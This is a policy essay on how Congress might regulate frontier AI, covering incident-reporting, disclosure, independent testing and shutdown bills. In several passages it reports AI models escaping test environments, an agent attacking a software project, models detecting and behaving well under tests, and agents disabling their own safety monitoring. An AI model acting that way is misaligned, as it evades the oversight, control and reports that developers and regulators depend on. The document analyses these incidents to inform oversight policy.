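Members of Congress in the 1960s often depended on the executive branch for technical advice, even when judging the executive's own projects. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise it independently. The office's board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Committees asked for studies, and the staff worked with outside experts to lay out policy options without choosing one. The office produced about 750 reports and other publications before it closed in September 1995.

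Republicans had won both chambers in 1994 and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending. The office cost about $22 million a year. Critics also said it was slow and duplicated other agencies' work. Some conservatives had distrusted it since the 1980s, when it questioned whether President Reagan's planned missile defences could work.

The six cases give little evidence on whether the office would improve the handling of AI. It had barely opened when the debate over recombinant DNA began, and its first major report on genetics came out in 1981, after the bills had died. It closed before Dolly and Facebook. Its studies often took more than a year, and an AI company may release several generations of models in that time, so a revived office would need to produce some advice within weeks. Even so, had it stayed open, the office could have helped with the cloning bills. Spivak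 and colleagues point out that many of them failed to separate cloning a person from cloning cells for research.

### Why Congress pays attention when it does

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts know about a problem but the public doesn't. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that somebody can fix the problem. When they learn what a solution would cost, many become discouraged or bored. Finally, the problem gets only occasional attention, although agencies and programmes that began during the alarm may continue.

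Recombinant DNA only partly fits Downs's cycle. Alarm rose after Asilomar and faded by 1978, but it faded partly because scientists had better evidence of safety, while Downs's theory is about people tiring of problems that remain unsolved. Social media fits badly for a different reason, which is that Congress has stayed interested in it for years and still passed little. The cycle is most useful as a warning about timing. If a campaign creates something permanent while the public is alarmed, as McMahon did, that remains after public attention fades.

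John Kingdon, a political scientist, offered a different account in 1984. He argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently. When all three come together, they briefly open what he called a policy window, and a law becomes possible if someone takes advantage of it. The 1962 drug law is a good example. Kefauver had spent more than two years on a bill, thalidomide gave the public a reason to care, and members facing an election did not want to oppose the bill. He would probably have got a weak law or none without thalidomide, and Congress might have held a few hearings on thalidomide and stopped there if he had not already had a bill.

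Having a bill ready does not guarantee success, though. The War Department had one ready in October 1945 and lost. Kingdon's theory is also easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because any law that passes can be taken as proof that a window was open. To test the theory, someone would have to say beforehand which conditions count as a window, then check how often laws follow.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained in 1993 why policy can stay the same for decades and then change suddenly. A small group of officials, legislators and companies often controls a subject, helped by a favourable public image. Opponents break that control by changing the image and taking the subject to a different committee, agency or court. Nuclear power was one of their main examples. While most Americans associated it with cheap electricity, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy faced little opposition.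 In the late 1960s and 1970s, critics drew attention to accidents and waste, and other committees began to hold their own hearings.

The scientists of 1945 had used the same method. After losing in May's committee, they took their case to McMahon's and changed the question from how to guard a weapon to who should govern a new science. Josh Hawley's hearing on rogue AI agents, held outside the obvious committees, is a small example of this method.

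In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied the politics of technology, described a more basic difficulty. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to choose the right controls. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. Congress had acknowledged this lack of knowledge in the opening section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which states that the social effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined".

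Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The NIH guidelines fit this advice because officials could loosen them without a new law. Social media shows the risk of waiting, because Facebook had more than two billion users by 2018. But a correctable rule helps only if people survive the mistake and notice it in time. People who expect superintelligence to cause extinction therefore have a reason to want strict controls before the evidence is complete. Critics can object that the danger may turn out to be as small as it was with recombinant DNA.

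### Where AI stands

Congress had begun paying far more attention to AI even before the break-ins of July 2026. The newest AI Index counts 5 witnesses at hearings related to AI in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The count was still 102 in 2025, whereas a simple version of Downs's cycle might predict that attention would collapse after its first peak.

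Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI in the congressional record more than tripled between the Congress of 2017–18 and the next one. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted only mentions in committee reports and found 136 in 2023 and 2024, up 83.8% from the previous two years, which implies about 74 in the earlier period. These counts don't show what people said about AI, because a committee report that praises AI for detecting tax fraud adds as much to the total as one that warns of extinction.

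The witnesses have also changed. Between 2017–18 and 2025, the share from companies rose from 13% to 37%, while the share from universities fell from 26% to 15% and the share from government fell from 35% to 10%. A mixed category that includes nonprofit groups grew to 38%. In 1945 the best-informed critics of the May–Johnson bill were scientists who had worked for the government during the war, whereas many of today's best-informed critics work for AI companies or recently did.

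More attention has led to more bills but few laws. Members of Congress proposed 171 AI-related bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024. Four passed in 2024, about 1.8% of that year's total, which is close to the rate for bills of all kinds. The count may miss AI provisions inside larger bills, such as the annual defence bill.

By Kingdon's account, December 2026 looks promising. The break-ins supplied a problem, members have written bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act, and voters have just changed the majority in both chambers. But a Republican president can veto whatever Democrats pass, and Kefauver's experience suggests that an incident may help a bill that would not have prevented it. A campaign should therefore check that its preferred bill deals with the failures of July, including how long Anthropic took to notice its own.

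### The cases nobody remembers

Atomic energy and thalidomide are famous partly because Congress acted. Historians have less reason to write about warnings that led to one uneventful hearing or none, so the well-known cases probably make Congress look more responsive than it is.

The distortion could be large. Suppose that 100 new technologies caused alarm and Congress passed laws on 10 of them. If historians wrote about all 10, but only 5 of the other 90, a reader would find laws in 10 of 15 cases, or 67%, when the true rate was 10%. Three of the six technologies in the table led to a major law within five years, but that doesn't show that AI has a 50% chance of doing the same.

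The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which creates embryos outside the body, was born in 1978, after years of warnings from prominent ethicists. Spivak and colleagues found 32 measures in Congress that mentioned IVF between 1977 and 1982, but 30 of them were really about abortion and when life begins. Neither of the other two passed.

Researchers could not get federal money for IVF research for more than a decade, although Congress had never voted to ban it. Officials required an ethics board to approve any project, and that requirement remained after the board lost its funding.

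Hindsight distorts the famous cases too. People remember recombinant DNA as a false alarm because no disaster followed. If an altered bacterium had killed thousands of people in 1980, the same lobbying by scientists would now be the standard example of experts talking Congress out of a law it needed.

A fairer study would begin with warnings rather than laws. A researcher could list every technology that scientists called dangerous in, say, the science pages of three newspapers between 1950 and 2000, then check which got a hearing, which got a law and which turned out to be dangerous.

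## What is the case for making AI developers disclose risks and report incidents?

AI developers know far more about their models than the government does, and no federal law makes them share most of it. Disclosure rules would require them to publish how they manage the most severe risks, report serious failures and let outsiders check their compliance. The rules would also protect employees who speak up. These are the mildest of the proposed safeguards, because a company could follow them all and still build almost anything it wanted. California already has such rules, and the main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. But the bill as introduced in July 2026 might not have required OpenAI or Anthropic to report the break-ins they disclosed that month.

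### What companies would have to do

An AI developer uses a safety framework to explain which dangers it tests for, what results would worry it and how it would respond. The leading developers first published these frameworks voluntarily, but a company can rewrite or ignore a voluntary promise. The *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require larger developers to publish a framework, follow it and justify any significant change within 30 days. The framework would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally.

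The bill is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Incident reporting is meant to stop companies from hiding failures that officials and other developers could learn from. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

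Larger developers would also hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. The auditor's pay could not depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. But the developer would choose the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opted in, could sue a developer that broke these rules for up to $1 million per violation per day. An incident report that arrived 30 days late could therefore cost $30 million. For a company with $5 billion in revenue over three years, that is 0.6% of the total.

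Whistleblower protection helps when a company hides something from both officials and auditors. Many existing laws protect employees only if they report illegal conduct, and a dangerous decision about an AI model may be legal. Contracts can also keep people from speaking out. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened in its exit papers to take away departing employees' vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the threat. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, would let AI workers who suffered retaliation complain to the Labor Department and then go to court.

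### From the June draft to the November revision

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger proposal. On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

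Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the speed and noted that the deadline for reporting incidents had fallen from 15 days to 72 hours. Under the bill, developers' duties depend on their size, and each size tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

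| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Report incidents; publish a risk report with each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish and follow a framework; annual audit; register; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

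The sponsors also dropped the whistleblower protections, which the LessWrong post had described as the best part of the June draft. Those protections covered the whole industry, had no expiry date and gave employees rights they could not sign away. The July bill would let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report an incident to the Under Secretary, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. But nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an employee who reported an incident.

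Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's job in one line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks and on licensing the organisations that assess the largest developers. The bill provides no money for this work, since the registration fees can only pay for the register.

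On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version. It would cover near misses and deception by models, add orders to correct failings, create a new office in the Commerce Department, and make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Targeted News Service carried her announcement, which said the full text would follow. The text matters, particularly whether it restores the whistleblower protections.

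H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce a new bill. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver the safeguards voters backed in the midterms.

### What would the government have learned about the break-ins?

The July bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

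- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke deception don't count)

The OpenAI break-in does not clearly fit any of these. The models were looking for the answers to a test, not for a frontier model's weights, and the known damage was far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. Getting out of a test environment is not necessarily deception. The best fit is loss of control, which the bill doesn't define. The government could argue that OpenAI had lost control of models that were active on the internet for days without its knowledge. OpenAI could reply that the models were doing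 the task it had set and that it could shut them down.

Anthropic would have an even stronger argument against reporting, because its models already had open internet access and did not have to break out of their test environment.

Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, wanted to add language on containment and pressed for a markup in September. The November changes on near misses could also solve the problem if the final text covers models that get out of a test.

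Suppose the law did cover both companies' cases. Public Citizen says OpenAI did not notice its break-in for a week. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, and the company found it in late July, so 100 days is a reasonable estimate of the delay. The table shows the number of days from the start of each break-in to the developer's legal deadline for reporting it.

| Deadline after discovery | OpenAI | Anthropic's earliest case |
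|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (July bill) | Day 10 | Day 103 |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | Day 14 | Day 107 |
| 15 days (June draft) | Day 22 | Day 115 |

Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have more than halved the wait in OpenAI's case but shortened it by only about a tenth in Anthropic's. The deadline runs from when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company that doesn't check its records has nothing to report. The Under Secretary could address this by making regular checks a minimum requirement for frameworks. If Anthropic had had to review its test records within a week, the government would have heard about the April case by early May.

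Hugging Face could have alerted the government before OpenAI did, because it detected the intrusion itself. It might not have known which company's model was responsible, but Commerce could have asked every registered developer to check. However, the bill requires the Under Secretary to review reports from developers but not from the public, so a victim's warning could go unread.

A developer would have to report the date, why the event was a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. Commerce could require more by regulation, such as the model's logs. The public might learn nothing from the report, because it would be confidential. Congress would receive only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting by January 2028. That information would be of little use to a committee preparing a hearing.

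The AI Incident Reporting Act, a rival bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would be more useful for that purpose. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* says the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. A chair who learned of a break-in that quickly could request documents while company staff still remembered what had happened.

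A reporting law may help most with incidents that companies would not otherwise disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their break-ins without a federal law. But Daniel Kokotajlo told the Senate in September that other rogue agents had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems. If he was right, a reporting law could have given officials an account of that incident too.

### What California and New York already require

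California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models above the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

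SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. An engineer who came across a problem by chance might not qualify.

California's SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly than the July bill does. Loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights count only if they cause death or injury, so the law probably did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to report the break-ins.

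New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026.

### One national rule or stronger state rules?

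President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Six months later, states were increasingly passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

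Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. The June draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake". He objected that the draft would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum, even though states had often acted on technology when Congress had not.

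The July bill would override fewer state laws, but the override would have no expiry date. States could not place new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. California's whistleblower protections might also survive, since they fall outside the three areas. The narrower clause helped win over some critics, and the consumer group Public Knowledge later endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

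Supporters of a single national rule argue that developers release the same model across the country. A company that has to report one incident to several states, with different deadlines and definitions, may spend more on lawyers without making anyone safer. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, calls this a "patchwork" that the bill would prevent. OpenAI has proposed a similar approach called "reverse federalism", which Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes as writing recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. Under a federal law, regulators could also use classified information about weapons that a state regulator would not have.

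The case against preemption is that Congress may not update its rules for years, while AI changes every few months. The July bill also has two gaps. First, its reporting duties apply only to developers above the computing threshold, but it would stop states from regulating catastrophic risk at any AI developer. A company could train a specialised biology model using a tenth of the threshold computing power without having to report to the federal government or follow new state rules. Second, the bill does not delay preemption, so state rules could lapse immediately, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks.

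Trahan's November change to a federal minimum would largely solve both problems. Like the federal minimum wage, it would let states set stricter rules but not weaker ones. It is politically difficult because companies and many Republicans want a federal law that would replace state ones. Obernolte may not support a version that leaves state laws in place, and Trump would have to sign it.

The Institute for Law & AI argued that Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. That seems a reasonable compromise if supporters can't get a federal minimum. Any override of state law should start only once the federal rules are working, and should expire unless Congress renews it.

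### Objections to disclosure

A company could publicly disclose that its new model was dangerous, then release it anyway. People who expect superintelligence to cause extinction may therefore see disclosure as a distraction. The FRONTIER Act goes beyond disclosure, with emergency powers in the July bill and correction orders in the November revision. Disclosure can also help people who already have some power over a company, such as customers, investors and members of Congress, but only if the warning comes in time and they are willing to act on it.

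Smaller companies worry about paperwork. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the July bill, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that it covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. This is true of the most expensive duties, which begin at $1 billion in AI spending, but the lowest tier has no spending minimum. The bill counts both a model's original training and later modifications towards the computing threshold, so a start-up that adapts someone else's very large model might have to report incidents and publish risk reports. The sponsors could fix this by stating how much computing a company must do itself to be covered.

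Exempting small companies has its own risk. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them under it.

Detailed reports could also help hackers or rival governments. The July bill lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they explain why and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. The greater danger may be that companies remove too much. Officials could formally challenge excessive redactions in the assessments of the largest developers, but the bill has no equivalent procedure for frameworks or ordinary audits. The government's collection of incident reports would also attract hackers, and the bill includes only a general instruction to protect it.

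Finally, companies would write the standards that auditors hold them to. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to stop a test only if a model breaks into ten outside organisations. If a model breaks into nine, the test can continue and the company will still pass its audit, because it kept its promise. The Under Secretary could prevent this by setting strict minimum requirements, but the bill mostly requires companies to describe their methods and doesn't specify how good those methods must be. It would require only the very largest developers to have an outside organisation judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

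## What is the case for independent testing and the power to stop a model?

Independent testing, done by people who don't work for a model's developer, can reveal dangers the developer missed or played down. The results matter more if someone can act on them, so several bills would let the government block a model's release or order a company to shut it down. There is a good case for both measures, but tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, and a shutdown order works only on copies that somebody still controls.

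### The government has already stopped a model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. In *AI is already too powerful*, Ted Lieu (2026), the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, writes that officials thought the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. He argues that officials had to improvise with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies. The rule set no threshold for acting and offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Congress is therefore deciding how to govern a power that the government has already used.

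The government has also encouraged testing, but has mostly kept it voluntary. The Institute for Law & AI describes an executive order that called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A future administration could drop either policy without asking Congress.

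### What each bill would do

The oldest of the main bills is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

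Developers would have to take part in the programme. The department would send each company a report on the risks it found, but the company could still release the model. Within 360 days the department would also recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which could include licensing. It would also have to suggest ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

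The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, its sponsors were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The sponsors argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill is mainly about models already in use. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down.

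The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents would include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They would also include unintended behaviour that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days, though the largest developers could keep paying for much longer.

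It isn't clear that the July break-ins would have counted under the bill. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and all the break-ins began as tests. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. Lieu opens his case for the bill with the Hugging Face break-in, so a constituent could reasonably ask him to close this gap at a markup. The text on Lieu's website also does not require testing before release, although 5 Calls says the bill does.

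The Senate Commerce draft would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating the draft with Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. They had not published any text by mid-September. Thune and Cruz lose control of the Senate's agenda in January, so the draft will then need support from Democratic leaders.

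Two House Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs said in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that "no industry gets to police itself". By 4 December the sponsors had a discussion draft, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the current proposals.

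Under that draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other rules would start after 18 months, a long wait given how quickly AI is advancing.

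Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed a full licensing system in the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before each release. Private organisations would do the testing under both this bill and Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers action | Possible result | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
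| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Training above 10²⁶ calculations | A report; no power to block a model that does badly | Congress, later | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | A covered incident | Limits, suspension or shutdown | Homeland Security Secretary | Introduced |
| Senate Commerce draft | Not settled by September | Release of a model judged unsafe | Blocked release | Government, with court review | No text by mid-September |
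| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Planned internal use or release | Blocked release | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Private organisations | Planned release | No approval | New Commerce regulator | Introduced |

Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse. The Kill Switch Act could work alongside any of the other bills, because they deal mostly with the period before a model goes wrong and it deals with what happens afterwards.

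### Who should do the testing?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues for private testers because specialist firms already have expertise that the government lacks, and competition gives them a reason to improve. The Commerce Department would license the testers and step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

However, there may not be enough of these firms. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government should start the testing and gradually hand it over to private firms. Khan points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. The case for government testing is persuasive for the next few years, provided Congress pays for it. The Hawley–Blumenthal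 bill includes no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes.

A shortage of testers matters most if the law sets a deadline. Khan describes a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, must evaluate each model before release, but the developer can release the model if CAISI misses the deadline. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and a team needs eight weeks to test one. A team working 48 weeks a year can test six models, so CAISI would need five teams to test all 30. With two teams, 18 models would legally reach the public without a finished evaluation.

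Without a deadline, the same staff shortage would delay useful models instead. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring full tests only for models that are substantially more capable than their predecessors, and by charging developers enough to pay for the staff.

Payment can also affect independence. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the money did not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). But these evaluators, like the FRONTIER Act's auditors, would still want to be rehired. It would be safer for developers to pay the Commerce Department and let it choose the evaluator.

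Someone must decide what counts as a pass, no matter who does the testing. In September, ARI (2026) and groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders to have the government decide, so that companies could not set themselves an easy test.

### Drugs and aircraft

Some officials in the Trump administration have considered licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines. Before selling a new medicine, a drug company has to show that it is safe and effective by testing it on a small group of people, then on larger ones. The FDA can withdraw its approval if problems appear later.

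Several parts of this system would work for AI. The developer could have to prove its case, an outside body could judge the evidence, and a model could go to a few hundred users before it went to millions. Regulators could keep monitoring the model after release.

The comparison is weaker on what the tests measure. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions at particular doses, but a general-purpose model has no such list of uses. Its abilities can also grow after release, when users connect it to new tools or find better ways to instruct it, and testers can't check for an ability that nobody has discovered yet. Unlike a drug, whose chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

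Aircraft certification is stricter about rare disasters. Regulators expect the chance of a failure that would destroy an airliner to be about one in a billion for each hour of flight. Engineers calculate this risk from the known failure rates of parts and the number of backups, rather than by flying a billion hours.

Nobody can yet do that calculation for a frontier model, because the model doesn't consist of separate parts with known failure rates. Testers mostly have to rely on trying it out. If a model does nothing dangerous in *n* tests, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, it could still fail once in every 1,000 tasks. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it could fail up to 1,000 times a day. To show a rate below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion clean tests, all resembling real use.

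Aviation also shows the risk of relying on the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing withheld important information about its flight-control software. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the plane worldwide, which they could do because they still had authority over it after approving it.

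### Can tests tell whether a model is safe?

Daniel Kokotajlo told the Senate that models increasingly recognise tests, and there is evidence for this. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (October 2026) replayed a scenario in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that someone was testing them. They may have become safer, or better at spotting tests. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports more signs of the same awareness.

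A test could be much weaker if dangerous models can recognise it. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous. If a test catches nine of them and fails none of the safe ones, one of the 91 models that pass is dangerous, or about 1%. If instead eight of the ten recognise the test and behave well, and the test catches only the other two, eight of the 98 models that pass are dangerous, or about 8%. The share was 10% before the test, so the government would learn very little from a pass.

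Tests are still useful for finding danger. If a model designs a working cyberattack during a test, testers know it can, even if it detected that it was being tested. A regulator could therefore treat a failure as strong evidence of danger and a pass as weak evidence of safety. After a pass, it would help for the regulator to say publicly that testers "found no serious danger in these tests" rather than certify the model as safe, because customers and developers who trust a certificate may relax other precautions.

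Evaluators can learn more if they see how a company uses its models day to day. METR had only six days to investigate OpenAI after the July break-in, but developers have since agreed to give evaluators more access. Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (November 2026) announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

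This kind of access has already produced results. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes three weeks of work by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, including training runs that OpenAI did not monitor at all when the work began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. A test of a finished model would probably not have found that problem.

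A company can end a voluntary agreement or refuse to sign one. For this reason, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argues that the law should require independent monitors. A law could also protect evaluators from losing access after a critical report and let them go to the regulator without the company's permission.

### What happens when someone orders a shutdown?

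In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (November 2026) reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is impressive if it works under pressure, which an independent evaluator could check by ordering an unannounced drill.

The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. According to Public Citizen, OpenAI took about a week to notice the July break-in, so faster detection would help much more than a faster switch. Detection can also fail if a model interferes with it. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened their own safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

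Copies are a harder problem because a model is a set of files, and switching off a company's computers does not affect a copy that a thief or the model itself has put elsewhere. The Kill Switch Act would have companies preserve a model's weights after an order, which would help investigators but also leave weights that someone could steal. The government would have to make sure that someone guarded those weights.

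A test before release is the last good opportunity to stop a downloadable model. Once it is published, thousands of people may have copies, many of them in other countries, and the developer can't recall them. These models are also close behind the best ones. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The Kill Switch Act mainly describes companies that provide a model through a hosted service, so it may not cover a company that only publishes weights.

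A sudden shutdown could also hurt people who depend on the model, such as patients at a hospital that uses it to schedule operations. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as slower options such as limiting a model's speed, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. An earlier version is probably the best backup in most cases, but only if the hospital has tried it beforehand and it doesn't have the same fault.

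### Making developers pay for harm

A duty of care could help with dangers that no tester thought to look for. After an accident, courts would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, so Congress would not have to list every danger in advance. The SAFE AI Act would go further by holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people or companies. Hugging Face, for example, might recover its costs from OpenAI without a long argument about what OpenAI should have foreseen.

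Khan sees liability for severe harm as a backstop that could give the other rules force, as long as the law grants no blanket immunity. Liability would also reduce false assurance, because a developer that passed a government test could still lose in court.

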